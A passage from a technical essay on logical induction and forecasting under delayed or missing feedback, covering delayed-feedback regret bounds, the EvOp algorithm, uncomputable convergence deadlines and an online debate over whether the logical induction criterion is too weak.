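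The unlimited version would, however, be compared with the same computable experts as $M$. If each bit arrives before the next forecast and the traders can read the past bits, the argument from bounded profit to bounded regret covers every computable expert. The live forecasts would then have bounded regret in squared loss against all of them. LIA lacks this guarantee because its traders must run in polynomial time.

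## What late or missing outcomes do to the guarantees

In expert advice and Solomonoff induction, the forecaster learns each answer before she makes the next forecast. With mathematical claims, she may learn the answer much later or never. If her forecast on day $n$ is about the $10^n$-th digit of pi, the digit-a-day process settles it on day $10^n$. After a million days, she has made a million forecasts and learned six answers.

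The proof of the mixture bound for logarithmic loss multiplies the daily probabilities together, which works only if each forecast takes all the earlier outcomes into account. Suppose a forecaster has to predict the result of a single coin toss a thousand times, and has two experts, one certain of heads and the other certain of tails. If she sees the result after her first forecast, she says 50% once and then copies the expert who was right. Her total loss is $\ln2$, or 0.69, exactly the bound for two experts. If she sees the result only after her last forecast, her safest choice is to say 50% every time, and her total loss is 693. Solomonoff's bound relies on the same multiplication.

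### Delays with a limit

If every answer arrives a fixed number of days late, the forecaster can still have an explicit bound. With a delay of nine days, she runs ten copies of her algorithm in rotation. The first copy forecasts on days 1, 11, 21 and so on, and by the time its turn comes round again it knows how its last forecast turned out. As Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) explain in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Marcelo Weinberger and Erik Ordentlich proved in 2002 that if the algorithm's regret after $T$ days is at most $f(T)$ without delay, a delay of $\tau$ days raises the bound to

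$$(\tau+1)\,f\Big(\frac{T}{\tau+1}\Big).$$

For multiplicative weights with sixteen experts and 10,000 days, a nine-day delay raises the bound from 118 to 372. For the Aggregating Algorithm, whose bound doesn't depend on $T$, the same delay raises the bound tenfold, from 1.39 to 13.9. No method can beat rotation in the worst case, because an opponent can keep the answers the same for ten days at a time, so that the forecaster in effect plays 1,000 rounds that each count ten times as much.

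Joulani and colleagues extend the method to delays that vary. For each forecast, the forecaster uses any copy that isn't waiting for an answer, or creates a new one if all of them are waiting. The number of copies, which replaces $\tau+1$ in the bound, is one more than the largest number of answers outstanding at any time. If the delays are independent random draws with an average of nine days, the expected maximum number of outstanding answers over 10,000 days is at most 47, even though a few answers may come extremely late. A bound proportional to $\sqrt T$ then grows by a factor of about 6.9.

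Delays do much less harm when the outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution. An old outcome is then as informative as a recent one, so a delay only leaves the forecaster with a few outcomes fewer to learn from. Joulani and colleagues show that in this case the delay adds to the regret instead of multiplying it.

The copies are unnecessary for many purposes. Quanrud and Khashabi show in *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays* that standard algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the sum of all the delays and a prompt answer counts as a delay of 1. A few very late answers therefore raise the bound only modestly. If ten answers out of 10,000 arrive a thousand days late, $D$ roughly doubles and the bound rises by about 40%.

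Similar bounds hold when the forecaster learns only the loss of the action she chose. *Online EXP3 Learning in Adversarial Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Bistritz, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) gives a bound that again has the sum of the delays under the square root. In its setting, losses due after the last round never arrive. In *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2025), the bound adds a separate term for the delays to the usual one.

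Other work improves the rates or removes the need for a known limit on the delay. For a class of prediction problems with structured answers, *Bandit and Delayed Feedback in Online Structured Prediction* (2025) reduces the order of the bound from $\sqrt{\tau T}$ to $\tau^{2/3}T^{1/3}$. With a delay of ten and 10,000 rounds, these are about 316 and 100, ignoring constants. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) shows how a single learner can handle unbounded delays by adjusting its learning rate as the answers arrive.

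These results don't help the forecaster of the digits of pi. After a million days she would have created nearly a million copies, almost all of which had made one forecast and learned nothing. The bound in terms of $D$ doesn't help either. Even if we count each delay only up to the horizon, the delays add up to about $T^2/2$, whose square root is about $0.7T$. A regret bound proportional to $T$ is uninformative because squared loss can't exceed 1 a day.

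### Delays that keep growing

These are only upper bounds, so they leave open whether a better forecaster could do well. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) prove in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* that in general none can. They work with random outcomes because the correct forecasts are then clear. The right probability is much less clear for a digit of pi that the forecaster knows how to compute but hasn't had time to work out. Each day the forecaster may learn the answers to some earlier claims, and some answers may never arrive. Experts may abstain. An expert is *Bayes-optimal* if, with probability 1, the answers to all the expert's forecasts eventually arrive, and if each forecast has the lowest possible expected loss given what the expert has seen so far.

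The counterexample uses a series of fair coins. The forecaster predicts the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and she doesn't learn how a coin landed until she has made all her predictions about it. Predicting 50% every time is Bayes-optimal, and after four coins it gives her a squared loss of about 278 over 1,111 forecasts.

Her regret can be measured against a gambler who always says 100% heads. If the fourth coin lands heads, his total loss is at most 111, even if the first three coins all landed tails. Her regret is then at least 166, or 15% of the number of forecasts. If the fourth coin lands tails, he has lost at least 1,000 and she is far ahead. The comparison never settles, because each new coin outweighs all the earlier ones together.

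No other forecaster can avoid this. Suppose a second gambler always says tails. Whatever the forecaster says about the fourth coin, her expected loss on it is at least 250, because nothing she has seen helps predict the result. One of the two gamblers is right about this coin, and his total loss is at most 111. Her expected regret against the better gambler is therefore at least 139, an eighth of the number of forecasts. It is at least that fraction of the forecasts at the end of every later coin too, so her average expected regret can't go to zero.

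Giving later forecasts less weight, so that every coin counts about equally in the total, works for this series. The same weights fail if the $k$-th coin comes up for prediction $10^{10^k}$ times. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor object that choosing the right weights for each environment would amount to building in the optimal forecaster from the start.

The paper's own algorithm, EvOp, compares experts on *independent subsequences*. After picking a forecast to score, it scores no other until that forecast's outcome arrives. In the example, it therefore scores at most one forecast per coin. A forecaster who says 50% loses 0.25 on each scored coin, while a gambler loses 0.5 on average, so the gambler keeps falling further behind, however often the coins repeat.

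In detail, EvOp compares experts $i$ and $j$ only on forecasts that differ by more than some margin $1/m$. It adds up the differences in loss along an independent subsequence of these forecasts, with a small allowance each time in favour of $i$. If $S_n(i,j,m)$ is the result after $n$ observations, the score of expert $i$ is

$$\max_{j,m}\big[\,i-j-m+S_n(i,j,m)\,\big],$$

and EvOp copies the expert with the lowest score among those who make a forecast. The terms $-j$ and $-m$ are needed because there may be infinitely many rivals, some of whom will beat any given expert by luck.

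The main theorem is that if some expert on the list is Bayes-optimal on an infinite subsequence of the claims, the difference between EvOp's loss and that expert's loss on those claims goes to zero. The optimal expert's score stays bounded with probability 1, while the score of any expert who keeps differing from the optimal one by a fixed margin grows without limit. So EvOp eventually chooses only among experts whose forecasts approach the optimal ones.

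The theorem gives a guarantee about individual forecasts, which no bound on average regret provides, but it requires an optimal expert. If the best expert on the list is good but not optimal, the theorem doesn't imply that EvOp will do as well as that expert. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor leave that problem open.

The bound on how long EvOp takes to agree with the optimal expert is also extremely weak. It applies to a finite list of experts who always make a forecast and never stop disagreeing. Let $g(t)$ be a day by which the answer to the claim of day $t$ has arrived, and $h(t)$ a day by which the experts have disagreed again after day $t$. We start at day 1 and apply $g$ and then $h$ repeatedly, for a number of rounds proportional to $\ln(1/p)$. From the day we reach, EvOp agrees with the optimal expert with probability at least $1-p$. Suppose $g(t)=2^t$ and the experts disagree so often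 that we can ignore $h$. Four rounds lead to day 65,536, and the fifth leads to a day whose number has 19,729 digits. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" acknowledges that "to call these bounds 'weak' is an understatement." If some answers never arrive, no such $g$ exists, so there is no bound.

### A trader with one dollar

Late settlement slows a trader in logical induction in the same way. Suppose all the claims are true, the claim of day $n$ settles on day $2^n$, and its price on day $n$ is always 90 cents. A trader who can afford to lose one dollar buys a share on day 1. Until that share settles, it is worthless in some plausible world, so buying a second would risk more than his dollar. The table shows his bets and the forecaster's regret in squared loss against an expert who always says 100%.

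| Bet | Placed on day | Settles on day | Trader's profit by then | Forecaster's regret by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | $0.10 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | $0.20 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | $0.30 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | $0.40 | 655 |
| 5 | 65,536 | $2^{65{,}536}$ | $0.50 | more than $10^{19{,}000}$ |

When outcomes arrived promptly, capping a trader's wealth at $C$ dollars kept the regret below $4\ln C$. Here the regret has reached 655, but the trader has made only 40 cents because he has been able to bet on only a handful of the claims. He would need a hundred bets to make ten dollars, and he would place the last on a day whose number is a tower of 99 twos, each the exponent of the one below. If he reinvested his winnings, he would need 23 bets.

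A larger budget doesn't help much either. With 900 dollars he could buy a share a day for the first thousand days. After that he could buy another only when an old one settled, which happens about once each time the number of days doubles. In a million days he would bet on about 1,020 claims.

A trader can sometimes get his money back before a claim settles. If the price rises to 98 cents a week after he buys, he can sell his share and bet again. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind, "Preemptive Learning". If the price of each day's claim sooner or later reaches at least some value $p$, then the prices on the day itself must eventually stay close to $p$ or above it. An error can therefore last longest when the market doesn't correct it before the claim settles.

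A trader much like the one-dollar trader appears in the proof of "Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies", the theorem behind the price of 10 cents for "the digit is a 7". The theorem concerns sequences of claims that all settle eventually. Such a sequence is *pseudorandom* with frequency $p$ if the fraction of true claims approaches $p$ on every infinite subsequence that an efficient rule can pick out. The rule may depend continuously on the prices, and may include a claim partially, with a weight between 0 and 1. The theorem states that, for such a sequence, the price of the day-$n$ claim on day $n$ converges to $p$.

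Suppose $p$ is 10%, but the price is below 8 cents infinitely often. The trader in the proof buys when the price is too low, and scales down its orders so that it never holds more than one share in claims that may still be open. To find out which claims have settled, it runs the deductive process, but only for $n$ steps on day $n$, because it has to stay within polynomial time. It may therefore treat a claim as open long after it has settled, which delays further purchases but doesn't increase the trader's risk.

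If $\varepsilon$ is the gap between $p$ and the threshold, 2 cents in this case, then from some day on his worth in every plausible world is at least

$$-1+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\times(\text{number of shares he has bought})$$

dollars. Since every claim settles in the end, the number of shares grows without limit, and he exploits the market. The proof makes no use of how fast it grows. If the claims settle on the schedule in the table, the trader can buy at most about five shares in the first 65,536 days, which at half a cent each is nowhere near enough to cover the −1.

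### Calibration with late answers

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the coins with claims about digits of pi. The claims come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and each cluster repeats the claim that one particular digit is even. The digits are so far out that nobody knows an efficient way to predict them, so the sensible price is 50 cents. But each completed cluster makes up at least 90% of all the claims so far, so the share of claims that have been true is at least 90% after a true cluster and at most 10% after a false one. A forecaster who always gives the sensible price therefore looks badly calibrated at the end of every cluster.

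To measure such errors, let $y_i$ be 1 if the axioms prove the claim of day $i$ and 0 if they disprove it. An efficient rule, which may again depend on the prices, gives each day a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, with an infinite total. The bias up to day $n$ is

$$b_n=\frac{\sum_{i\le n}w_i\,\big(\mathbb{P}_i(\phi_i)-y_i\big)}{\sum_{i\le n}w_i}.$$

*Recurring unbiasedness* states that for every such rule, $b_n$ comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again, and that if it converges, it converges to zero. This permits the swings in the example, where $|b_n|$ is at least 0.4 at the end of every cluster and $b_n$ passes through zero whenever it changes sign.

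If the rule selects the days when the price is near 80 cents, the theorem becomes a statement about calibration. A forecaster who has priced too many false claims at 80 cents could hide this from a calibration test by also pricing some claims she knows are true at 80 cents. The theorem covers this case too, because an efficient rule that tells the two kinds of claim apart would expose both errors.

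*Unbiasedness from feedback* guarantees that $b_n$ actually converges to zero, but it restricts the weights. The rule may pick only days spaced so widely that an efficient program can work out the answer to each chosen claim by about the time the next one comes up. If finding the answer to the claim of day $n$ takes about $2^n$ steps, the days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 are far enough apart. The condition depends on how long the answers take to compute because traders in logical induction don't see the list of published theorems.

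Neither theorem determines the price of a claim in the middle of a cluster. To do that, Garrabrant and colleagues strengthen their theorem on pseudorandom sequences, citing the paper on unbounded delays for the reasoning. The stronger version tests a sequence only with *patient* weights. Weights are patient if, for some function $f$ that grows as fast as the delays require, the total weight between day $n$ and day $f(n)$ stays below a constant. A patient test therefore can't put nearly all its weight on the latest cluster. If the digits are hard to predict, the clusters pass every patient test with a frequency of one half, and the theorem then implies that the prices of all the claims approach 50 cents.

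A logical inductor therefore finds the right price in an example where no forecaster's average regret against the two gamblers goes to zero. As with EvOp, the result depends on there being an efficient rule for the correct frequencies, here "always one half". But nothing in EvOp makes the probabilities of related claims consistent. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor point out that its probabilities for a statement and its negation needn't add up to 1.

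### Undecidable sentences

Some sentences are never proved or disproved. One example is the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they neither prove nor disprove it. Such a sentence has no outcome $y$ to put in the formula $(p-y)^2$, so neither loss nor regret is defined. One could leave these sentences out of the score, as EvOp's theorem and both theorems on unbiasedness do, but then a forecaster could assign them any probabilities without affecting her score.

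Logical induction can still value bets on the sentence, because every plausible world assigns it a truth value. As with any sentence that never settles, buying it every day at 50 cents doesn't count as exploitation. The criterion therefore allows that price by itself, but it restricts combinations of prices.

Suppose the process has published a proof that $\phi$ and $\psi$ can't both be true, but never settles either. Let their prices be 30 and 40 cents, and the price of "$\phi$ or $\psi$" be 60 cents. A trader can sell a share in each of the first two for a total of 70 cents and buy a share in the third for 60. The payoffs cancel out in every plausible world, so he keeps 10 cents. If the prices stayed there, he could repeat this every day and exploit the market, so in the limit the third price must equal the sum of the other two.

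Gaifman showed that probabilities are fully coherent if they meet three conditions: every theorem has probability 1, every disprovable sentence has probability 0, and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader like this one to prove that the limiting prices meet each condition. The limiting prices therefore describe a probability distribution over all the worlds consistent with the axioms, and the limiting price of the continuum hypothesis is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. Another logical inductor may give those worlds a very different probability, and no outcome will ever show which was more accurate.

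This way of valuing bets also delays the one-dollar trader. An open claim ties up his dollar just as an undecidable one would, and in general no algorithm can tell him which open claims will settle. He avoids the wait only if his profit is the same in every plausible world from the start. The trader who buys both a sentence and its negation has this fixed profit, because the rule for "not" makes exactly one of the two true in every world.

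Traders who rely on other mathematical facts have to wait for a proof. The slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. If the prices of the three possible outputs on input $n$ add up to 95 cents, a trader who buys one share in each will make 5 cents. But until the process publishes that one of the three claims is true, which may take as long as running the program, all three are false in some plausible worlds, and in those worlds the trader has lost 95 cents.

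## Why no convergence rate follows, and whether that matters

Even if every answer arrived the next day, the logical induction criterion wouldn't determine when a forecaster's prices become good. This is partly because of how Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation, and a stricter definition would help. It is also because no program can work out in advance how long a proof will take to find.

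### Nonsense for a billion days

A logical inductor remains a logical inductor if you set every price on day 23 to zero, or even if you replace the first billion days of prices with random numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property closure under finite perturbations.

To see why, suppose a trader exploits the altered prices. Its order on any day is a formula in the prices so far. We can build a second trader that uses the same formulas on the original prices, but replaces each reference to a price from the first billion days with the altered price, written as a fixed number. Its program can store all these numbers because only finitely many sentences have a price above zero on any day. The program is enormous, but its length is fixed, so it still runs in polynomial time.

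After the first billion days, the two traders place the same orders at the same prices, so their worths can differ by at most a fixed amount. If one trader has limited losses and unlimited winnings, so does the other. No efficient trader exploits the original prices, so none exploits the altered ones.

A logical inductor need not price "1+1=2" above 90 cents from day 1,000 on. If we take any logical inductor and set that price to zero on day 1,000, the result is still a logical inductor. The same is true for any other day, so the criterion implies no explicit deadline for anything.

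Explicit regret bounds are much stricter. The Aggregating Algorithm's regret against sixteen experts never exceeds 1.39. A forecaster who gives rain a 0% chance on two rainy days, when one of the experts gave it 100% both times, has already exceeded that bound.

The difference comes from the unspecified constants, not from the use of bets. A forecaster who only has to dominate $M$ up to some unspecified constant can also make nonsensical predictions for a billion days, as long as she never gives a possible string probability zero, because this only makes her constant much smaller.

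### Deadlines for theorems

Even explicit constants would not give a computable convergence rate. The price of every provable sentence converges to a dollar, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute a function $f(\phi,\varepsilon)$ such that the price of every provable $\phi$ stays above $1-\varepsilon$ after day $f(\phi,\varepsilon)$. This holds for every logical inductor whose axioms are strong enough to describe computations.

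Suppose a program did compute $f$. Then we could decide whether any given sentence $\phi$ is provable by running two searches side by side:

- Go through all possible proofs, and answer "provable" on finding a proof of $\phi$.
- Go through all days $n$ and whole numbers $b$, and answer "not provable" on finding a pair with

$$n>f\big(\phi,\tfrac1b\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)\le1-\tfrac1b.$$

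A computer can carry out both searches, because the prices and $f$ are computable. If $\phi$ is provable, the first search eventually finds a proof. The second search finds nothing, because after day $f(\phi,1/b)$ the price is always above $1-1/b$.

If $\phi$ is not provable, the first search finds nothing. By non-dogmatism, the limiting price is below a dollar. Suppose it is 97 cents, and take $b=50$. From some day on, the price stays below 98 cents, which is $1-1/50$, so the second search succeeds on some day after $f(\phi,1/50)$. The procedure therefore always stops with the right answer.

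But no procedure can decide provability for axioms of this strength. If the axioms prove only true claims about whole numbers, they prove "this program stops" exactly when the program stops, because the record of a finished run can serve as a proof. A procedure that decided provability would therefore also decide which programs stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this is impossible.

A computable overestimate of $f$ wouldn't work either, because any function at least as large as $f$ is also a valid deadline, and the proof rules out every computable deadline. However fast a computable function grows, some theorems have prices that settle later than the deadline it gives.

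This proof uses arbitrarily small tolerances. In *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, an online discussion of the theory, a participant called Alex gives an argument that works even for a coarse tolerance. Suppose we could compute, for every sentence, a day after which its price stays within 25 cents of its limit. We could then put each sentence in pile A if its price on the following day is above 50 cents, and in pile B otherwise. Every provable sentence would land in pile A and every disprovable one in pile B.

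No program can sort sentences this way. Let $\psi$ be a sentence that is true exactly when the program puts $\psi$ in pile B. If the program puts $\psi$ in pile B, we can prove $\psi$ from the axioms by tracing the program's steps, so $\psi$ belongs in pile A. If the program puts $\psi$ in pile A, we can disprove $\psi$ in the same way, so $\psi$ belongs in pile B.

This argument applies to every computable forecaster whose probabilities tend to 1 for provable sentences and to 0 for disprovable ones, so a better algorithm can't avoid the problem. The argument doesn't use traders or bets.

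A small change to LIA shows where the delay comes from. Once the deductive process has published a sentence, we fix its price at a dollar, and MarketMaker searches for the other prices as before. Trading a published sentence at a dollar gains nothing in any plausible world, so the proof that LIA satisfies the criterion still works. Each theorem's price now reaches a dollar by a clear deadline, the day the process publishes the theorem. In the standard example, the number of that day is the length of the theorem's shortest proof.

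The function we can't compute is essentially the length of the shortest proof. If we could compute an upper bound on it from the theorem alone, we could decide provability by checking every proof up to that length. A logical inductor can assign high probability to many theorems long before their proofs appear, but no program can compute for every theorem when that will happen.

For some kinds of claim, there is a computable deadline by which the modified LIA assigns probability 1 to the right answer. If the process publishes one digit of pi a day, the modified LIA does this for the $10^n$-th digit by day $10^n$. This isn't much use, since the digit has been published by then.

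### How much work fits into a day

A third set of difficulties is specific to LIA. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that its running time isn't well defined until someone chooses the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders and MarketMaker tries the fractions. They wrote their definitions to make the theorems clear, not to make the algorithm fast. For logical inductors in general, they expect a trade-off between how long the day-$n$ prices take to compute and how quickly prices converge as $n$ grows, but they leave it to others to quantify.

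The simplest way to trade one for the other is to skip days. If we use only a logical inductor's prices from days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, renumber those days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and speed up the deductive process to match, the result is again a logical inductor. A trader that exploited the new prices could exploit the old ones by trading only on those days. It would have more time for each order than before, because the time limit for day $2^n$ is longer than the limit for day $n$.

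If a price used to settle within a cent of its limit by day 1,048,576, it now does so by day 20. But the prices for day 20 now take as long to compute as the prices for day 1,048,576 did, so this saves no computing time. A convergence rate counted in days therefore means little unless we also know how much computation each day takes. No computable way of skipping days makes the deadlines for theorems computable.

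We also can't make each day's computation too short, because no logical inductor runs in polynomial time. To see why, let $\chi_n$ be a self-referential sentence that is true exactly when its price on day $n$ is below 50 cents. If the prices took only polynomial time to compute, a trader could run the forecaster's program, find out the day's price before placing his order, and so know whether $\chi_n$ is true. He would then buy a share for less than 50 cents if it is true, or sell one for at least 50 cents if it is false.

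Either way, the trader makes at least 50 cents once the process settles the sentence. It orders a fixed number of shares regardless of the price, which satisfies the continuity rule. By waiting for each bet to settle before making the next, it limits its risk and exploits the market. A logical inductor's running time must therefore exceed any given polynomial on infinitely many days.

We can improve some of this by choosing a sensible order for the traders, giving them better weights, or searching for prices more cleverly. We can also restrict the criterion to faster traders, which would make it easier to satisfy.

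### Holes that close at different times

The online discussion was mainly about whether the missing rates matter. It began with a critical essay by Robert, who posts as IAFF User 240. He doesn't dispute the theorems, but he argues that the criterion is too weak to pick out good forecasters. It covers whether a trader can make an infinite profit, but not how soon the forecaster "plugs the hole" that the trader was using.

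Robert also argues that convergence happens separately for each trader. Suppose trader 1 profits from one kind of mistake, trader 2 from another, and so on without end. For each trader, there is a day after which mistakes of the kind it exploits stay below, say, one cent. But these days may have no maximum, so there may never be a day when all the mistakes are that small. In LIA, for example, only the first thousand traders have entered the market by day 1,000, and the others have had no effect on the prices.

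Another participant replied that a single efficient trader can enforce consistency among a growing set of sentences, search for proofs in many different ways and bet on many statistical patterns at once. Robert's objection therefore doesn't mean that a logical inductor learns one small fact at a time. The inductor eventually does well against any finite number of such traders at once, which this participant considered "pretty good".

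A market can't guarantee a day after which no trader can make a large profit, because traders can have answers stored in their programs. If nobody can predict six consecutive digits of pi, a bet that pays a dollar on any one of the million possibilities should cost about a millionth of a dollar, and a trader who happens to have stored the right one can multiply his money by a million. The same can happen on any later day with other digits.

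We can instead ask for a limit on each trader's profit that depends on how complicated the trader is, as LIA's profit cap does. Robert accepted that a uniform deadline is impossible but blamed the framework. Garrabrant and colleagues had chosen to define good reasoning by what efficient traders can win. He thought that if this choice leads to a property that is too weak, and the obvious way to strengthen it is impossible, they might be looking at the problem at the wrong level of "resolution".

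He is right that the criterion itself gives no rates. But the stored digits are a problem for any standard that compares a forecaster with all programs. An expert with the answers stored in its program also beats Solomonoff's $M$ for a while, and the guarantee for $M$ only limits its total extra loss, by an amount that grows with the length of that program.

### Cutting the list short

In one of Robert's examples, we stop adding traders to LIA after some huge number of them, say $10^{100}$. The theorem that LIA satisfies the criterion then no longer applies, because nothing prevents the excluded traders from making unlimited profits. But trader $k$ enters on day $k$, so prices stay exactly the same through day $10^{100}$, and no one will ever see a difference. Robert concludes that if the forecasts we see are good, the theorem about the infinite list can't be the explanation.

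Kosoy answered that shortening the list of traders is less damaging than it sounds, because no trader still on the list can exploit LIA. Each theorem about logical inductors relies on particular traders. For example, the proof that the prices of an efficiently listed sequence of theorems rise to within a cent of a dollar needs one trader who buys them whenever they are cheaper than that. If that trader is on the shortened list, the conclusion still holds.

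Robert replied that the original theorems guarantee infinitely many such properties, and a finite list keeps only finitely many. To find out which ones, we would have to go through the proofs again, because the paper doesn't give the order of the traders.

Kosoy's answer is correct, but I would put its consequence differently from either of them: the proof contains more information than the theorem.

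LIA's profit cap for each trader holds with or without the traders who come later, but the theorem establishes only that the cap is finite. A mixture of experts is easier to truncate because its theorem includes the explicit bound $\ln(1/w_i)$. Dropping all experts after the millionth doesn't change this bound for the others.

### Finding a root by trying every fraction

Robert explains why convergence alone doesn't impress him by comparing two ways of finding a root of an equation. Newton's method uses the slope of a curve to improve each guess, while the other method tries all fractions in an arbitrary order. He says the second is "just trolling you", even though both eventually get as close as we like to the root.

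The equation $x^2=2$ shows how large the difference can be. Starting from 1, Newton's method is within a millionth of $\sqrt2$ after four steps. Trying the fractions between 1 and 2 in order of denominator takes about 295,000 attempts to get that close, at 1393/985. In a less helpful order, the first fraction that close could come arbitrarily late.

Kosoy saw two differences between this example and logical induction. First, everyone knows in advance that some fraction lies close to the root, so we learn nothing from a proof that the search succeeds, whereas it was not obvious that any computable forecaster could withstand every efficient trader. Second, she found the list of fractions contrived, unlike the market, although she admitted this was a matter of taste.

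The first difference seems to me the important one

A result without rates can still be worth having. Before 2016, one could reasonably have doubted that computable prices could be coherent in the limit, learn from patterns and resist self-referential sentences all at once. Kosoy calls the logical induction result an existence proof. Much of theoretical computer science is asymptotic in the same way, she says, and a well-known paper by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, on when two people's forecasts come to agree, gives no rates either.

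But an existence proof is no evidence that LIA, or anything built like it, makes good forecasts within a lifetime. The comparison with the fractions holds here, because LIA goes through its traders in an arbitrary order and MarketMaker looks for prices by trying one list of fractions after another.

### Does the order express a belief?

Kosoy's other defence was that the speed of convergence always depends on the starting point. A Bayesian learns slowly if the correct hypothesis had a low prior probability. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for a million days, nobody can tell them apart before then. She expects simple traders to be more useful than complicated ones and would list them first.

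Her example was structural risk minimization, a method from statistics. Suppose we want to fit a polynomial to some data but don't know which degree to use. A higher degree always fits the old data at least as well, but may predict new data worse. The method therefore gives each class of curves a penalty that grows with its VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is.

Robert thought this example supported his side, because ordering the classes by flexibility lets us find a good one while we still have little data, though other orders would also succeed eventually. Kosoy replied that the method works for any growing sequence of classes, including the first $n$ hypotheses on an arbitrary list, and that we start with low degrees because we expect most real-world curves to be smooth. Robert objected that this expectation isn't the only reason, since the statistician Vladimir Vapnik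 derives a rate and a formula for the error that includes the VC dimension.

A list of yes/no prediction rules shows how the two points fit together. Give rule $i$ a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and test all the rules on $m$ independent examples. With a probability of at least 95%, every rule's true error rate is at most its observed error rate plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/w_i)+\ln20}{2m}}.$$

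With 10,000 examples, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for a rule of weight $\tfrac12$, 2.9 points for weight $2^{-20}$ and 19 points for weight $2^{-1000}$. We can choose any weights, as Kosoy says, and they help only if the good rules get large ones. But the formula is explicit for every choice of weights, and Robert finds such a formula missing from the logical induction criterion.

### Can we trust a price on a particular day?

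Alex's objection goes further than Robert's. Alex argues that an asymptotic result is encouraging if such results usually come with good performance in practice. For example, after someone finds an algorithm that takes $n^{12}$ steps, a faster one may well follow. But an exponential-time algorithm gives no such hope if the problem is known to have no polynomial-time solution. Alex thinks logical induction is like the second case, except that the barrier is computability rather than efficiency. Researchers may find ways to compute each day's prices faster, but the number of days needed for accurate prices will still exceed every computable bound.

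Alex grants that some theorems about logical inductors concern patterns in the prices, which may appear long before the individual prices are close to their limits. But these patterns also hold only "eventually", and in general no computable deadline exists for them either. For example, one theorem implies that if an efficient program lists a sequence of provable sentences, one per day, the price of the day's sentence approaches a dollar. One such sequence repeats the same sentence every day. A way to compute deadlines for all sequences would therefore also give a way to compute a deadline for every provable sentence, which is impossible.

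The uncomputable deadlines are less damaging than Alex suggests, because Solomonoff induction has them too. Even if the sun has risen every day so far, the probability $M$ assigns to its not rising tomorrow shrinks toward zero at no computable rate. We can still trust $M$ to some extent, because its total error has a limit that depends on the complexity of the data. LIA's profit cap similarly limits total error on claims that settle by the next day, but not on theorems whose proofs are still far away, because a trader with limited funds can't keep betting on a theorem until it is proved.

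Kosoy told Alex that she cared much less about formal logic than about forecasting, where observations keep arriving. Robert called this a non sequitur because rates matter even more to a forecaster. Both have a point. If each answer arrives before the next forecast, nobody has to wait for proofs, so most of Alex's objection no longer applies. But the observations can change abruptly on a date no forecaster can predict.

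### A criterion with constants

By the end of the discussion, Robert wrote that he and Kosoy were "roughly on the same page". Kosoy agreed that the criterion alone is too weak, and Robert agreed that the ideas behind LIA might lead to good algorithms and that the worthwhile results would concern a particular, well-chosen order of traders. Kosoy had also given her inequality for each gambler's profit, which she compared to the standard mistake bounds of online learning.

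We can combine these suggestions into a stricter criterion. Let $\ell$ be the length in bits of a trader's program, including its time limit. From the day he enters the market, we require for every budget $b$ and every day $n$ that if his worth has stayed above $-b$ dollars in all plausible worlds up to day $n$, it has never exceeded

$$3\cdot2^{\ell+b}$$

dollars in any of them. LIA meets this requirement if we weight the traders by program length.

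A billion days of nonsense prices would violate the stricter criterion. Suppose the price of "1+1=2" is stuck at 50 cents after the process has published the sentence. A trader who starts with one dollar and stakes everything each day doubles his money daily, without risk. If his program has 100 bits, his limit is $3\cdot2^{101}$ dollars, and he passes it on the 103rd day. A finite record of prices can therefore violate the criterion, so we could test it. The criterion still gives no computable deadline for theorems, since no criterion for computable prices can.

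Kosoy's forecaster learns from *incomplete models*, which give only a range for the probability of each observation, such as 60% to 70%. Her published theorem is asymptotic, but in the discussion she guessed that the forecaster's total deviation from a correct model's range would also have an explicit bound, which would depend on the starting weight of the relevant gambler.

For yes/no observations that arrive daily, the trader who stakes half his wealth times $d$ is enough to prove a bound of this kind. Let $d_t$ be the distance from the price to the nearest end of the range, or zero if the price is inside it. The trader buys when the price is below the range and sells when it is above. If the true probability lies in the range, his expected gain per share is at least $d_t$, and the earlier inequality $\ln(1+x)\ge x-x^2$ shows that the logarithm of his wealth grows by at least $\tfrac14d_t^2$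 a day on average. If his wealth can never exceed $C$ dollars, then

$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[d_t^2\big]\;\le\;4\ln C.$$

If this gambler has weight $2^{-20}$ in Kosoy's market, and the weights of his copies halve with each extra dollar of budget, her inequality caps his profit at about 4.2 million dollars. The sum is then at most 61, so the price can be expected to lie 10 or more percentage points outside the range on at most about 6,100 days. This bound assumes that an efficient program can compute the range, and it again doesn't identify which days those will be.

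Robert still doubted that the criterion would have much to do with whether a practical algorithm succeeds. He wrote that it might serve as a sanity check, but perhaps the wrong one, because the failures it rules out could be ones that a fast program has to allow. This is true of polynomial-time programs, because self-referential sentences make them all fail the criterion, however well they predict everything else. A fast forecaster could at best satisfy a weaker version, in which the traders have less time to compute than the forecaster does.
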